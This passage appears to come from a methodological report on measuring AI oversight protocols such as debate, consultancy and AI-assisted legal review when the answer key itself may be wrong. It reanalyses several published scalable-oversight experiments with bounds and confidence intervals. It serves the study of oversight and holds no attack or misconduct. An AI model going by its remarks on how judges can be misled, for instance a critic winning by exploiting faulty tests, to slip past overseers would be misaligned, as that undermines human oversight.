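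The minimum-tolerance test in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* allows for this. It finds the smallest amount by which the observed shares would have to move, with the same limit for every cell, before a solution exists. It rejects the assumptions if this amount exceeds

ε = √[ln(2K/α) ÷ 2N],

where K is the number of cells, N is the number of items and α is the accepted risk of a false rejection. This is the Hoeffding band, based on Wassily Hoeffding's inequality for how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value. For eight cells and α = 5%, ε is 12 percentage points with 200 items and 5.4 points with 1,000.

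The test is conservative. The protocols' disagreement rate would have to fall from 17% to 10% for both to have 95% long-run accuracy. Lowering each of the four discordant cells by 1.75 points would be enough, and the test doesn't reject because that change is well within the 12-point band. Yet if the true disagreement rate were 10%, the chance of 34 or more disagreements in a batch of 200 would be less than 0.2%. Experimenters who suspect a particular conflict in advance should test for it directly.

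### A simple band for the bounds

The same band gives a confidence set for any quantity the program can bound. The experimenters let the parts of each cell add up to anything within ε of the observed share, rather than exactly to it, while still requiring all the cells to total 100%. For any sample size, the resulting range contains the whole identified set at least 95% of the time, and computing it requires no resampling.

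It is also very wide. This is what it does to S's apparent lead of 7 points, treating the engineer as always right:

| | 200 patches | 1,000 patches, same shares |
|---|---|---|
| Band for each cell | ±12.0 points | ±5.4 points |
| S's lead, using the band | −29 to +36 | −14 to +23 |
| S's lead, using an ordinary 95% interval | 7 ± 5.6 | 7 ± 2.5 |

This method is conservative for three reasons. Hoeffding's inequality gives a cell that holds 3% of the patches the same margin as one that holds half, although the smaller cell's share varies much less from sample to sample. The formula also adds the risks of error in the eight cells as if no two could be wrong together. Finally, the program lets all the cells be wrong in the most damaging directions at once. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* recommends less conservative alternatives when precision matters.

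### Covering the true value or the whole range

Suppose the experimenters limit expert error to 3%. S's lead is then between 1 and 13 points before accounting for sampling error. Each bound has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the experimenters need to decide how much to widen the range.

The margin to add for sampling error depends on what the interval should contain. Early methods aimed to cover the whole identified set. Guido Imbens and Charles Manski pointed out in 2004 that there is usually one true value, and that a narrower interval is enough to cover it. If the identified set is wide compared with the sampling error, the interval can realistically miss a true value near the lower end only on that side. The full 5% risk can be assigned to that side, so a 95% interval needs to extend 1.64 standard errors beyond each estimated bound instead of 1.96.

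| What the interval contains 95% of the time | Added at each end | S's lead |
|---|---|---|
| The true lead | 1.64 standard errors | −3.7 to +17.7 |
| The whole range of possible leads | 1.96 standard errors | −4.6 to +18.6 |

Either way, 200 patches are too few to confirm that S is better. If the shares stayed the same, it would take about 4,500 patches to bring the lower end of the narrower interval above zero.

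The smaller multiple fails when the range is narrow. If the error limit were close to zero, the interval could miss the true lead on either side, so adding 1.64 standard errors would cover it only 90% of the time. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* describes Jörg Stoye's 2009 solution, which checks whether the two ends are close together and uses the larger multiple if they are. It also cites an argument for covering the whole range when the interval will guide a cautious decision. That argument applies to a manager using minimax regret, because that rule depends on both ends.

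The lower and upper bounds can also conflict when they come from different data or assumptions. Suppose one batch of patches implies that an overseer is at least 90% accurate and a separate batch implies at most 84%, each with a standard error of 2.5 points. Subtracting 1.64 standard errors from the lower bound and adding 1.64 to the upper bound gives an interval from 85.9% to 88.1%. This interval is narrow only because the bounds conflict, so its width is not a sign of precision. If they conflicted a little more, the interval would be empty.

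Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, proposes also computing a precision-weighted average of the two bounds and a 95% interval around it. The reported interval covers both this interval and the one computed from the bounds. Here the average is 87% and the final interval runs from 83.5% to 90.5%. Stoye proves that the 1.64 multiple is valid for bounds estimated from separate samples, and simulations in the paper support it unless the two estimates are very strongly correlated. This interval prevents false precision, but the experimenters still need to find out why their bounds disagree.

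### Why the bootstrap can fail

Researchers often estimate sampling error with the bootstrap. They draw items at random from their data, with replacement, until they have a new sample of the same size, and then recompute the result on that sample. They repeat this thousands of times and see how much the result varies.

This can go wrong when a bound contains a minimum or maximum. The upper bound on S's lead is q1 − q2 + 2 × min(e, q2), where q1 and q2 are the shares of patches on which only S or only T matches the engineer. Suppose e is 5%, q1 is 12% and the true q2 is 5%, so the bound is 17 points. If the sample gives a q2 of either 4% or 6%, the estimated bound is 16 points. Sampling error in q2 in either direction lowers the estimated bound, by about 1.2 points on average with 200 patches, which makes the range look too narrow.

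The bootstrap doesn't reproduce this reliably because it resamples around the observed q2, which usually lies to one side of 5%. In *Inference on Directionally Differentiable Functions*, Fang and Santos (2014) prove that when estimates have approximately normal errors in large samples, the standard bootstrap works only if the formula applied to them is fully differentiable at the true values, which rules out a kink like this one. Their examples include the larger of two averages. *Valuing Winners* (2026) works through that case and shows that the kink appears exactly when the averages are equal.

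Bootstrapping the ends of such intervals directly isn't valid in general, even with smaller resamples, as Andrews and Han (2009) show in *Invalidity of the bootstrap and the m out of n bootstrap*. The answer to a linear program often has kinks too, because a small change in the table can change which constraints determine it. Fang and Santos instead bootstrap the underlying averages, for which the bootstrap works, and separately estimate how the formula responds to small changes around the kink.

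### Testing one candidate at a time

Obradović tests candidate pairs of values for the overseer's sensitivity and specificity instead of bootstrapping the ends of the range. He writes the bounds as *moment inequalities*, which require certain averages over the items to be no higher than zero. For each pair, the test measures how far the sample violates each inequality, in standard errors, and compares the largest violation with a critical value from the bootstrap. The confidence set contains every pair that passes.

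In the earlier example with 1,000 patches, an engineer with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity implied 176.5 flaws, of which the reviewer could have caught at most 167.6. For the reviewer's sensitivity to be 100%, the reviewer would have had to catch 8.8 more. The standard error of that gap is about 7.3 patches, so the gap is 1.2 standard errors and sampling error could easily explain it. The upper bound on the reviewer's sensitivity therefore rises from 95% to 100%.

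For the COVID-19 tests, Obradović checked a grid of 100,000 candidates, using 500 bootstrap samples to set the critical values. A preliminary step identifies inequalities that are far from being violated, so that they don't inflate the critical value. In large samples, the confidence set covers every point in the identified set with at least the stated probability, even for the least favourable population the method allows. One condition is that all four cells of the agreement table have shares safely above zero. An overseer who almost never flags a patch the engineer passed would come close to violating this condition.

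A joint confidence set is wider than necessary if the reader cares about only one number. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* gives an example with ten independent estimates. One estimate's interval, read off the joint 95% set, extends 4.28 standard errors on each side, compared with 1.96 for an interval built for that estimate alone.

Budanova and Mbakop test each candidate for the value of a linear program by checking whether a related set of inequalities has a solution. Earlier tests of this kind could give intervals that stayed wide no matter how much data researchers collected. Adding estimated limits on the size of the unknowns makes the intervals shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size.

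An error limit estimated from a calibration sample also has sampling error. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) includes this error in a test that uses an AI judge to check whether a model's failure rate is below a threshold. Suppose the judge grades 10,000 answers. From 100 human labels, 25 of them failures, we estimate that it catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers. At a threshold of 25%, about 98% of the variance in the test comes from the 100 human labels.

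### Overseers who judge many items

Obradović and Feng and colleagues assume that items are independent draws, as does the Hoeffding formula above. Oversight experiments often break this assumption because each reviewer judges many items. A careless reviewer makes more mistakes throughout a batch, so 20 verdicts from one reviewer contain less information than one verdict from each of 20 reviewers.

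Suppose ten pairs of reviewers each judge 20 of the 200 patches, with one member of each pair using S and the other using T. Let ρ be the correlation between S's lead on one patch and its lead on another patch judged by the same pair. By the formula used earlier for correlated judges, the 200 patches are then worth about

200 ÷ [1 + (20 − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, that is 69 patches, and the standard error of S's lead rises from 2.9 to 4.9 points.

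Experimenters can allow for this dependence by resampling whole pairs, with all their patches. They should apply the resampling to the eight shares, because applying it to the ends of the bounds would bring back the problem with kinks. With only ten pairs, even resampling whole pairs may understate the error. The Hoeffding band remains valid if every pair judges the same number of patches and N is the number of pairs, but it widens to 54 points with ten pairs and 24 with fifty. For other kinds of dependence, *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* refers readers to a 2010 method by Donald Andrews and Gustavo Soares.

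What counts as a separate observation depends on the claim. The original comparison used two reviewers, so its standard error describes how the result might change if those same two people judged new patches, but not how other reviewers would do. A thousand verdicts from one AI model can support a claim about that model, but they are a single observation for a claim about AI overseers in general. Items can also be related, for example when one AI agent repeats the same bug in twenty patches.

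If one engineer labelled the whole batch, a systematic blind spot affects every resample in the same way, so calculations of sampling error won't capture it. The error limit has to cover it instead.

### What to report

A study of an oversight protocol should give readers enough to replace its assumptions with their own:

1. **The full joint counts.** For two protocols and an expert, these are the eight counts in the first table of this section, preferably with a file that links each verdict to its item and overseer. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, the larger set of 28,194 texts recorded only how many of the three AI judges had called each text toxic. The toxic share could then be anywhere from 55.4% to 100%, and there was no way to recover the tighter bounds that each named judge's votes might have given.
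2. **Each assumption and the evidence for it.** An error limit of 3% means little unless readers know whether it came from a random audit, planted flaws or a guess. The report should also say if any combination of assumptions had no solution.
3. **The bounds under each assumption.** The list should follow Manski's order, starting with no assumptions and adding one at a time.
4. **Sampling error, in a separate column.** *The Linear Programming Approach to Partially Identified Models* (2025) recommends reporting both an estimate and a confidence region. For a 3% error limit, the web shop would report a lead of +1 to +13 points from the table and −3.7 to +17.7 after sampling error. More patches could remove at most the difference between the two. The report should also state whether the interval covers the true value or the whole range, and whether the calculation treats items or overseers as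 the independent draws.

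## Testing the bounds on published oversight experiments

No published oversight experiment appears to report bounds like these for the protocols it compares. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* bounds what panels of AI judges can show about a batch of texts. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) bounds how often an AI agent succeeds at its tasks when the judge grading it can err. In one of its examples, the researchers had no usable evidence about the judge's errors on a fifth of the agent's runs, so the agent's success rate could be anywhere from 44.5% to 64.5%. The true rate was 52.5%.

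The results below are new calculations from each study's published figures. They use the half-gap condition, under which a 10-point lead is guaranteed to be real only if the answer key is wrong on fewer than 5% of the items.

### The first debate experiments

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, people who chatted with an AI model while answering hard questions did better than the model alone or people without its help. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) then compared debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time and the judge has to work out the truth by asking questions.

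*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports the same comparison with AI advisers. Human judges answered questions about stories they couldn't read. Across 953 judgments, they chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. Debate still has the lower error rate if the answer key is wrong on fewer than 5% of those judgments.

Both studies used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions, and the 2023 study provides some evidence about the accuracy of QuALITY's answer key. The researchers in that study reviewed each mistaken verdict and blamed a faulty question or answer for 4% of the mistakes in consultancies and 13% in debates. If the same percentages applied to the 2024 study, faulty items would explain mistaken verdicts in about 1% of its consultancies and 1.6% of its debates. Faulty items could be more common than that, because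 the review didn't cover verdicts that matched a wrong key.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) replaced the human judges with AI models weaker than the debaters. Debate beat consultancy again, but the paper calls consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the evidence on critique is also mixed. An AI critic helped individual code reviewers, but a reviewer with the critic did no better than the model alone.

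### A worked case: 92 people before and after a debate

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report everything needed for the full calculation in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. For their experiment, they wrote 100 pairs of statements on scientific and technological topics such as nuclear fusion and exoplanets, with one true statement in each pair. Non-experts recruited online each chose the statement that seemed true, read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

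The published percentages give these counts for the 92 people:

| | Matches the key after the debate | Doesn't match after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the key before | 34 | 4 |
| Doesn't match before | 19 | 35 |

Accuracy, as scored by the key, rose from 41.3% on the first answers to 57.6% on the second. We can treat the first answers as unaided review and the second as review with debate, which makes the 23 changed verdicts the discordant items. The gain is 15 judgments, or 16.3 points, so review with debate is still more accurate if the key is wrong on fewer than 8.2% of all judgments. To reverse the ranking, the key would have to be wrong on at least 8 of the 19 verdicts that the debates seemed to correct.

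Carro and colleagues took the true statements from sources such as NASA and wrote the false ones to match. No domain experts checked them. One pair concerns US policy on supersonic passenger aircraft in the 1970s. According to the key, it is true that the United States banned such flights, and false that it had paid for research and then dropped the idea as unviable. But Congress did stop funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, so the "false" statement is at least partly right.

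The experiments with AI judges provide a rough check on the rest of the key. After reading the debates, Gemini 3 Flash matched the key 96% of the time. If the key is right on at least half of the items Gemini got wrong, the key's own error rate is at most 4%, the rate at which the two disagree. Gemini's answers before the debates matched 93% of the time, which would give a limit of 7%. The assumption could fail because Gemini probably learned from many of the same public sources the researchers used.

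| Limit on the key's error rate | Gain from debate, in points | Lowest gain after sampling error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (a gold standard) | 16.3 | 6.6 |
| 4% | 8.3 to 24.3 | 0.2 |
| 7% | 2.3 to 25.0 | −5.8 |
| 10% | −3.7 to 25.0 | −11.8 |
| None | −25.0 to 25.0 | −32.4 |

The gain has a standard error of 4.9 points. The last column subtracts 1.96 standard errors in the first row, where the range is a single point, and 1.64 in the others. With sampling error included, the largest key error rate at which the bounds still show a gain falls from 8.2% to 4.1%, just above the limit inferred from Gemini. These intervals don't correct for the number of comparisons in the study. Carro and colleagues make that correction and report a p-value of 0.028, assuming the key is perfect.

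An expert could remove most of the doubt about the key by checking the statements behind the 23 changed verdicts. Carro and colleagues have published their data, so this would need perhaps a few days' work and no new participants.

Some of the debate group's before-and-after gain may not be due to debate, because the group began with fewer right answers than chance would give, and people who guess badly once tend to do better if they guess again. A separate group of 80 people went through consultancy instead, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate therefore finished 8.9 points ahead of consultancy, and that lead holds if the answer key's error rate is below 4.4%. But with so few people in each group, the 95% interval for the lead runs from about −6 to +24 points even if the key is perfect.

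The AI judges' results are also hard to interpret, because small errors in the answer key could reverse them. On the same set of statements, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%. GPT-5.2's gain holds as long as less than 2.8% of the key is wrong, and Claude Sonnet 4's loss holds as long as less than 3.2% is. If up to 4% of the key could be wrong, either model's true accuracy could have risen or fallen.

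### Recovering the counts from published totals

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment with 68 people, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Half the participants held mainstream views about COVID-19 and half were sceptics. They judged 121 claims about the disease, with advice from AI systems that could cite reference sources. The answer key came from a dataset whose labels experts had checked against journal articles.

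Over 448 debates, judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, a gain of 31 correct judgments. The study reports how often judges changed their answers, but not the full before-and-after table. Mainstream judges changed their answers in 24.1% of 232 debates (56 changes), and sceptics did so in 28.2% of 216 (61 changes). Corrections and new errors therefore total 117 and differ by 31, so judges corrected 74 answers and changed 43 from right to wrong.

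The gain holds if the key's error rate is below 3.5%, but it is less secure than that sounds. It would disappear if the key were wrong on 13% of the changed verdicts. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, the key would have to be wrong on 33% of the changed verdicts to erase the gain, because their debates turned far fewer right answers into wrong ones.

The same people also took part in 448 consultancies, after which they were 60.0% accurate. Debate, which led consultancy by 10 points, stays ahead if the key's error rate is below 5%, or about 6 of the 121 claims if each claim came up equally often. This limit is very pessimistic because each claim appeared on average in three or four debates and as many consultancies, and six wrong labels could erase the lead only if people agreed with the key after every debate on those claims and disagreed with it after every consultancy. Counts of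 agreement with the key for each claim would therefore probably give a tighter bound.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average in ten widely used test sets. We can use this as a comparable error rate, but it is only a rough guide to claims about medicine because the test sets cover images, text and audio.

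### Legal review with an AI assistant

Oversight matters most on tasks where only an expert can determine the right answer. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) studied one such task in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. When someone doesn't respond to a debt lawsuit, a court can rule for the creditor by default, but staff must first check that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In the experiment, 66 law students checked seven requirements in real cases from Los Angeles. Some worked alone, and others saw an AI assistant's recommendations with quotations from the case files.

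Across 204 pairs of reviews of the same cases, the unaided students were right on 88.4% of requirements on average and the assisted students on 93.7%. The assisted students would still be ahead if the answer key were wrong on less than about 2.6% of requirements, roughly half the 5.3-point difference.

The answer key was the majority verdict of three other law students, who had more time and detailed guidelines. Before the majority vote, annotators disagreed on 12% of cases for the hardest requirement and on none for the two easiest, with an average of 5.4%. If their errors were independent and equally common, the majority would be wrong only 0.4% of the time, too rarely to overturn the assistant's lead. If their errors instead had a correlation of 0.4, similar to that between AI judges, any two annotators would both be wrong on about 2.2% of verdicts. The majority is wrong whenever two of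 the three are, so its error rate would be at least that high and could easily exceed 2.6%.

Another reason to worry about shared errors is that the same legal team defined the requirements for both the annotators and the AI assistant. If the team misread a statute, the assistant would repeat the mistake, and students who followed its advice would get credit for agreeing with the key.

The court's own decisions would have made a much worse answer key. The court had granted all 92 requests in a random sample, although the annotators found six with defects serious enough to block a judgment. A student scored against those decisions would have lost credit for every bad request they caught.

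Worledge and colleagues don't publish joint counts of the two groups' verdicts. On the hardest requirement, which concerns the date of the last payment, accuracy rose from 78% to 88%, so the verdicts could have differed on anywhere from 10% to 34% of cases. Anywhere in that range, the 10-point lead holds if the answer key is wrong on fewer than 5% of all cases. If the verdicts differed on 10% of cases, the key would have to be wrong on 50% of those to erase the lead, and an expert might have to recheck 20 cases to settle the matter. If they differed on 34%, an error rate of 15% on those cases would be enough, and the expert might have to recheck 70.

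Another requirement, that the amount a creditor asks for match the original complaint, shows why accuracy isn't enough. On this check, the assistant improved accuracy by only one case in 204, so a single wrong label could reverse the ranking. But the unaided students caught 11 of the 18 cases with this defect, a false approval rate of 39%, while the assisted students caught 17, a rate of 6%. Six labels in the key, or about 3%, would have to be wrong to erase that difference.

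### When the overseer could simply defer

An oversight protocol should also do better than trusting the AI. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question an AI model that was right on exactly three of their four questions when asked directly. Half the participants also read arguments the AI had written for both answers.

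| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| People alone | 55% |
| People who questioned the AI | 69% |
| People who also read both arguments | 73% |
| AI alone | 75% |

With 384 answers in each group, the 4-point difference between the two kinds of help is well within sampling error. In the worst case, errors in 2% of the answer key would also be enough to erase it.

Together, the two groups were 71% accurate, significantly worse than the AI. That ranking, too, holds only if the answer key's error rate is below 2%, although errors in the key could make the humans look better or worse than they were. If the key is wrong on a question where it marks the AI wrong, a person who seemed to catch the AI's mistake was either talked out of the right answer or never had it.

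Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. On general-knowledge questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Much of the original benefit may have come from people answering the questions they already knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. In the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (2026), they warn that their own null results apply only to the simple protocols they tested.

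### Tasks with checkable answers

The uncertainty about the answer key almost disappears when a computer can check answers exactly. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) used 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning where an answer is right only if every cell matches a hidden grid. One AI proposed an answer, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was right. In the consultancy version, the proposer defended its answer without a critic.

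Elasky and colleagues report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers, instead of accuracy. Debate led consultancy by 14.0 points (95% interval 6 to 23) with one pair of models and by 15.7 points (6 to 26) with another. Unless some puzzles are faulty, sampling error is the only uncertainty in these leads. The intervals are wide, but more puzzles would narrow them.

The team also tested 976 programming problems, using hidden tests as the answer key. With a large Qwen model in the debates and a smaller one as the judge, macro-F1 was 0.692 for consultancy and 0.833 for debate. The half-gap condition applies to accuracy, so it can't be used directly on these scores. The larger model failed about 26% of these problems when working alone. If about the same share of the programs were wrong, and the judge rejected about that many after the debates, the published scores imply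 accuracies of roughly 79% and 87%. Debate would then still lead if up to about 4% of the test results were wrong.

Tests can be wrong more often than that. In an earlier experiment using BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, Elasky and Nakasako found that judges wrongly approved 90% of faulty programs after a debate, compared with 30% when they saw only the proposed answer. They later traced much of the difference to flaws in the tasks. An AI-run review of all 1,140 tasks found problems in 57%, mostly ambiguous instructions and tests that rejected valid programs.

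In one task, a program had to produce a series covering every day in a date range, including the first and last. The range from 1 to 10 January has ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved them, and the test failed them. The scoring therefore recorded a false approval when the judge was right. Debate may be especially vulnerable to this problem, because a critic can win by pointing out that a sound program will fail a bad test.

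### Which rankings survive

The fifth column of the table gives half the apparent gap for each comparison. The sixth gives half of what remains after subtracting 1.64 standard errors from the gap, with standard errors calculated as if every judgment were independent. Many participants judged several items, so the correct figures in the sixth column are probably lower.

| Comparison | Judgments | Accuracy by the key | Same items? | Key error the lead survives | After sampling error | Best evidence on the key's error rate |
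|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science statements: after debate vs before | 92 | 57.6% vs 41.3% | Yes | 8.2% | 4.1% | Up to 4%, inferred from an AI judge |
| Science statements: debate vs consultancy | 92 and 80 | 57.6% vs 48.8% | Same pool | 4.4% | None | Up to 4%, inferred from an AI judge |
| COVID-19 claims: debate vs consultancy | 448 and 448 | 70.1% vs 60.0% | Same pool | 5.0% | 2.4% | At least 3.3% in other test sets |
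| COVID-19 claims: after debate vs before | 448 | 70.1% vs 63.2% | Yes | 3.5% | 1.5% | At least 3.3% in other test sets |
| Debt cases: AI-assisted vs unaided | 204 pairs | 93.7% vs 88.4% | Yes | 2.6% | 1.5% | 0.4% if annotators err independently, otherwise perhaps over 2% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban: both arguments vs none | 384 and 384 | 73% vs 69% | Same pool | 2% | None | At least 3.3% in other test sets |
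| Law, medicine and Lojban: AI alone vs assisted people | 768 | 75% vs 71% | Yes | 2% | 0.8% | At least 3.3% in other test sets |
| Stories: debate vs consultancy | 953 in total | 88% vs 78% | Same test set | 5% | About 3% | At least 1% to 2% |
| Programs: debate vs consultancy | 976 | About 87% vs 79% | Yes | About 4% | About 3% | Unknown; about 30% of tasks were broken in one audited set |

The ranking on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is the most secure result, though the table omits it because no accuracies are available. Debate's lead on the stories and the gain on the science statements are less secure. Both hold if the rough estimates of key error are close to the truth, but the science result holds only narrowly.

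The legal assistant's lead depends on whether the annotators made the same mistakes, which an audit by practising lawyers could test. A 3.3% error rate alone would not eliminate debate's lead over consultancy on the COVID-19 claims, but sampling error is not negligible. The gain from before to after debate on those claims is even less secure. Even with a perfect answer key, the small advantage of reading both arguments would not be secure, nor would debate's lead over consultancy on the science statements.

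A ranking that fails this test may still be right, because mistakes in the answer key can also shrink the measured lead of the protocol that seems to be ahead. On the science statements, the gain could be as high as 25 points.

### Smaller gaps need better keys

Debate's lead often shrinks when the judge gets better. Elasky and colleagues reran the programming experiment with a stronger judge and with simpler instructions for it. The debates themselves stayed the same:

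| Judge | Consultancy (macro-F1) | Debate (macro-F1) | Debate's lead, in points | Test errors that could erase it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, original instructions | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 | About 4% |
| Smaller model, simpler instructions | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 | About 2% |
| Larger model, original instructions | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 | About 1% |
| Larger model, simpler instructions | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 | About 0.5% |

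The figures in the last column are approximate because they are scaled from the earlier 4% estimate in proportion to the lead. Debate's score hardly changed, while consultancy's rose by 13 points. One explanation is that the judges mostly adopted the critic's verdict, so a better judge added little. But faulty tests could also hold down debate's score, because a judge's correct verdict counts as an error when the test result is wrong.

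As overseers improve, errors in the answer key also make up a larger share of their apparent mistakes. In the reviews in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, faulty questions explained a larger share of the mistakes in debates than in consultancies, which is consistent with this.

Suppose two future protocols agree with an expert key on 97% and 95% of items. The 2-point lead guarantees that the first protocol is more accurate only if the key is wrong on fewer than 1% of items, and few of the audited expert keys have error rates close to that low.

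However, relabelling the items on which protocols disagree takes less work as the protocols improve. With two possible verdicts, these protocols can differ on at most 3% + 5% = 8% of items. In a batch of 1,000, better-qualified experts would have to judge at most 80, so they could spend more than ten times as long on each as if they relabelled the whole batch. The comparison would need a batch of about 1,000 anyway, since even with a perfect key, distinguishing a 2-point lead from chance could take around 760 items.
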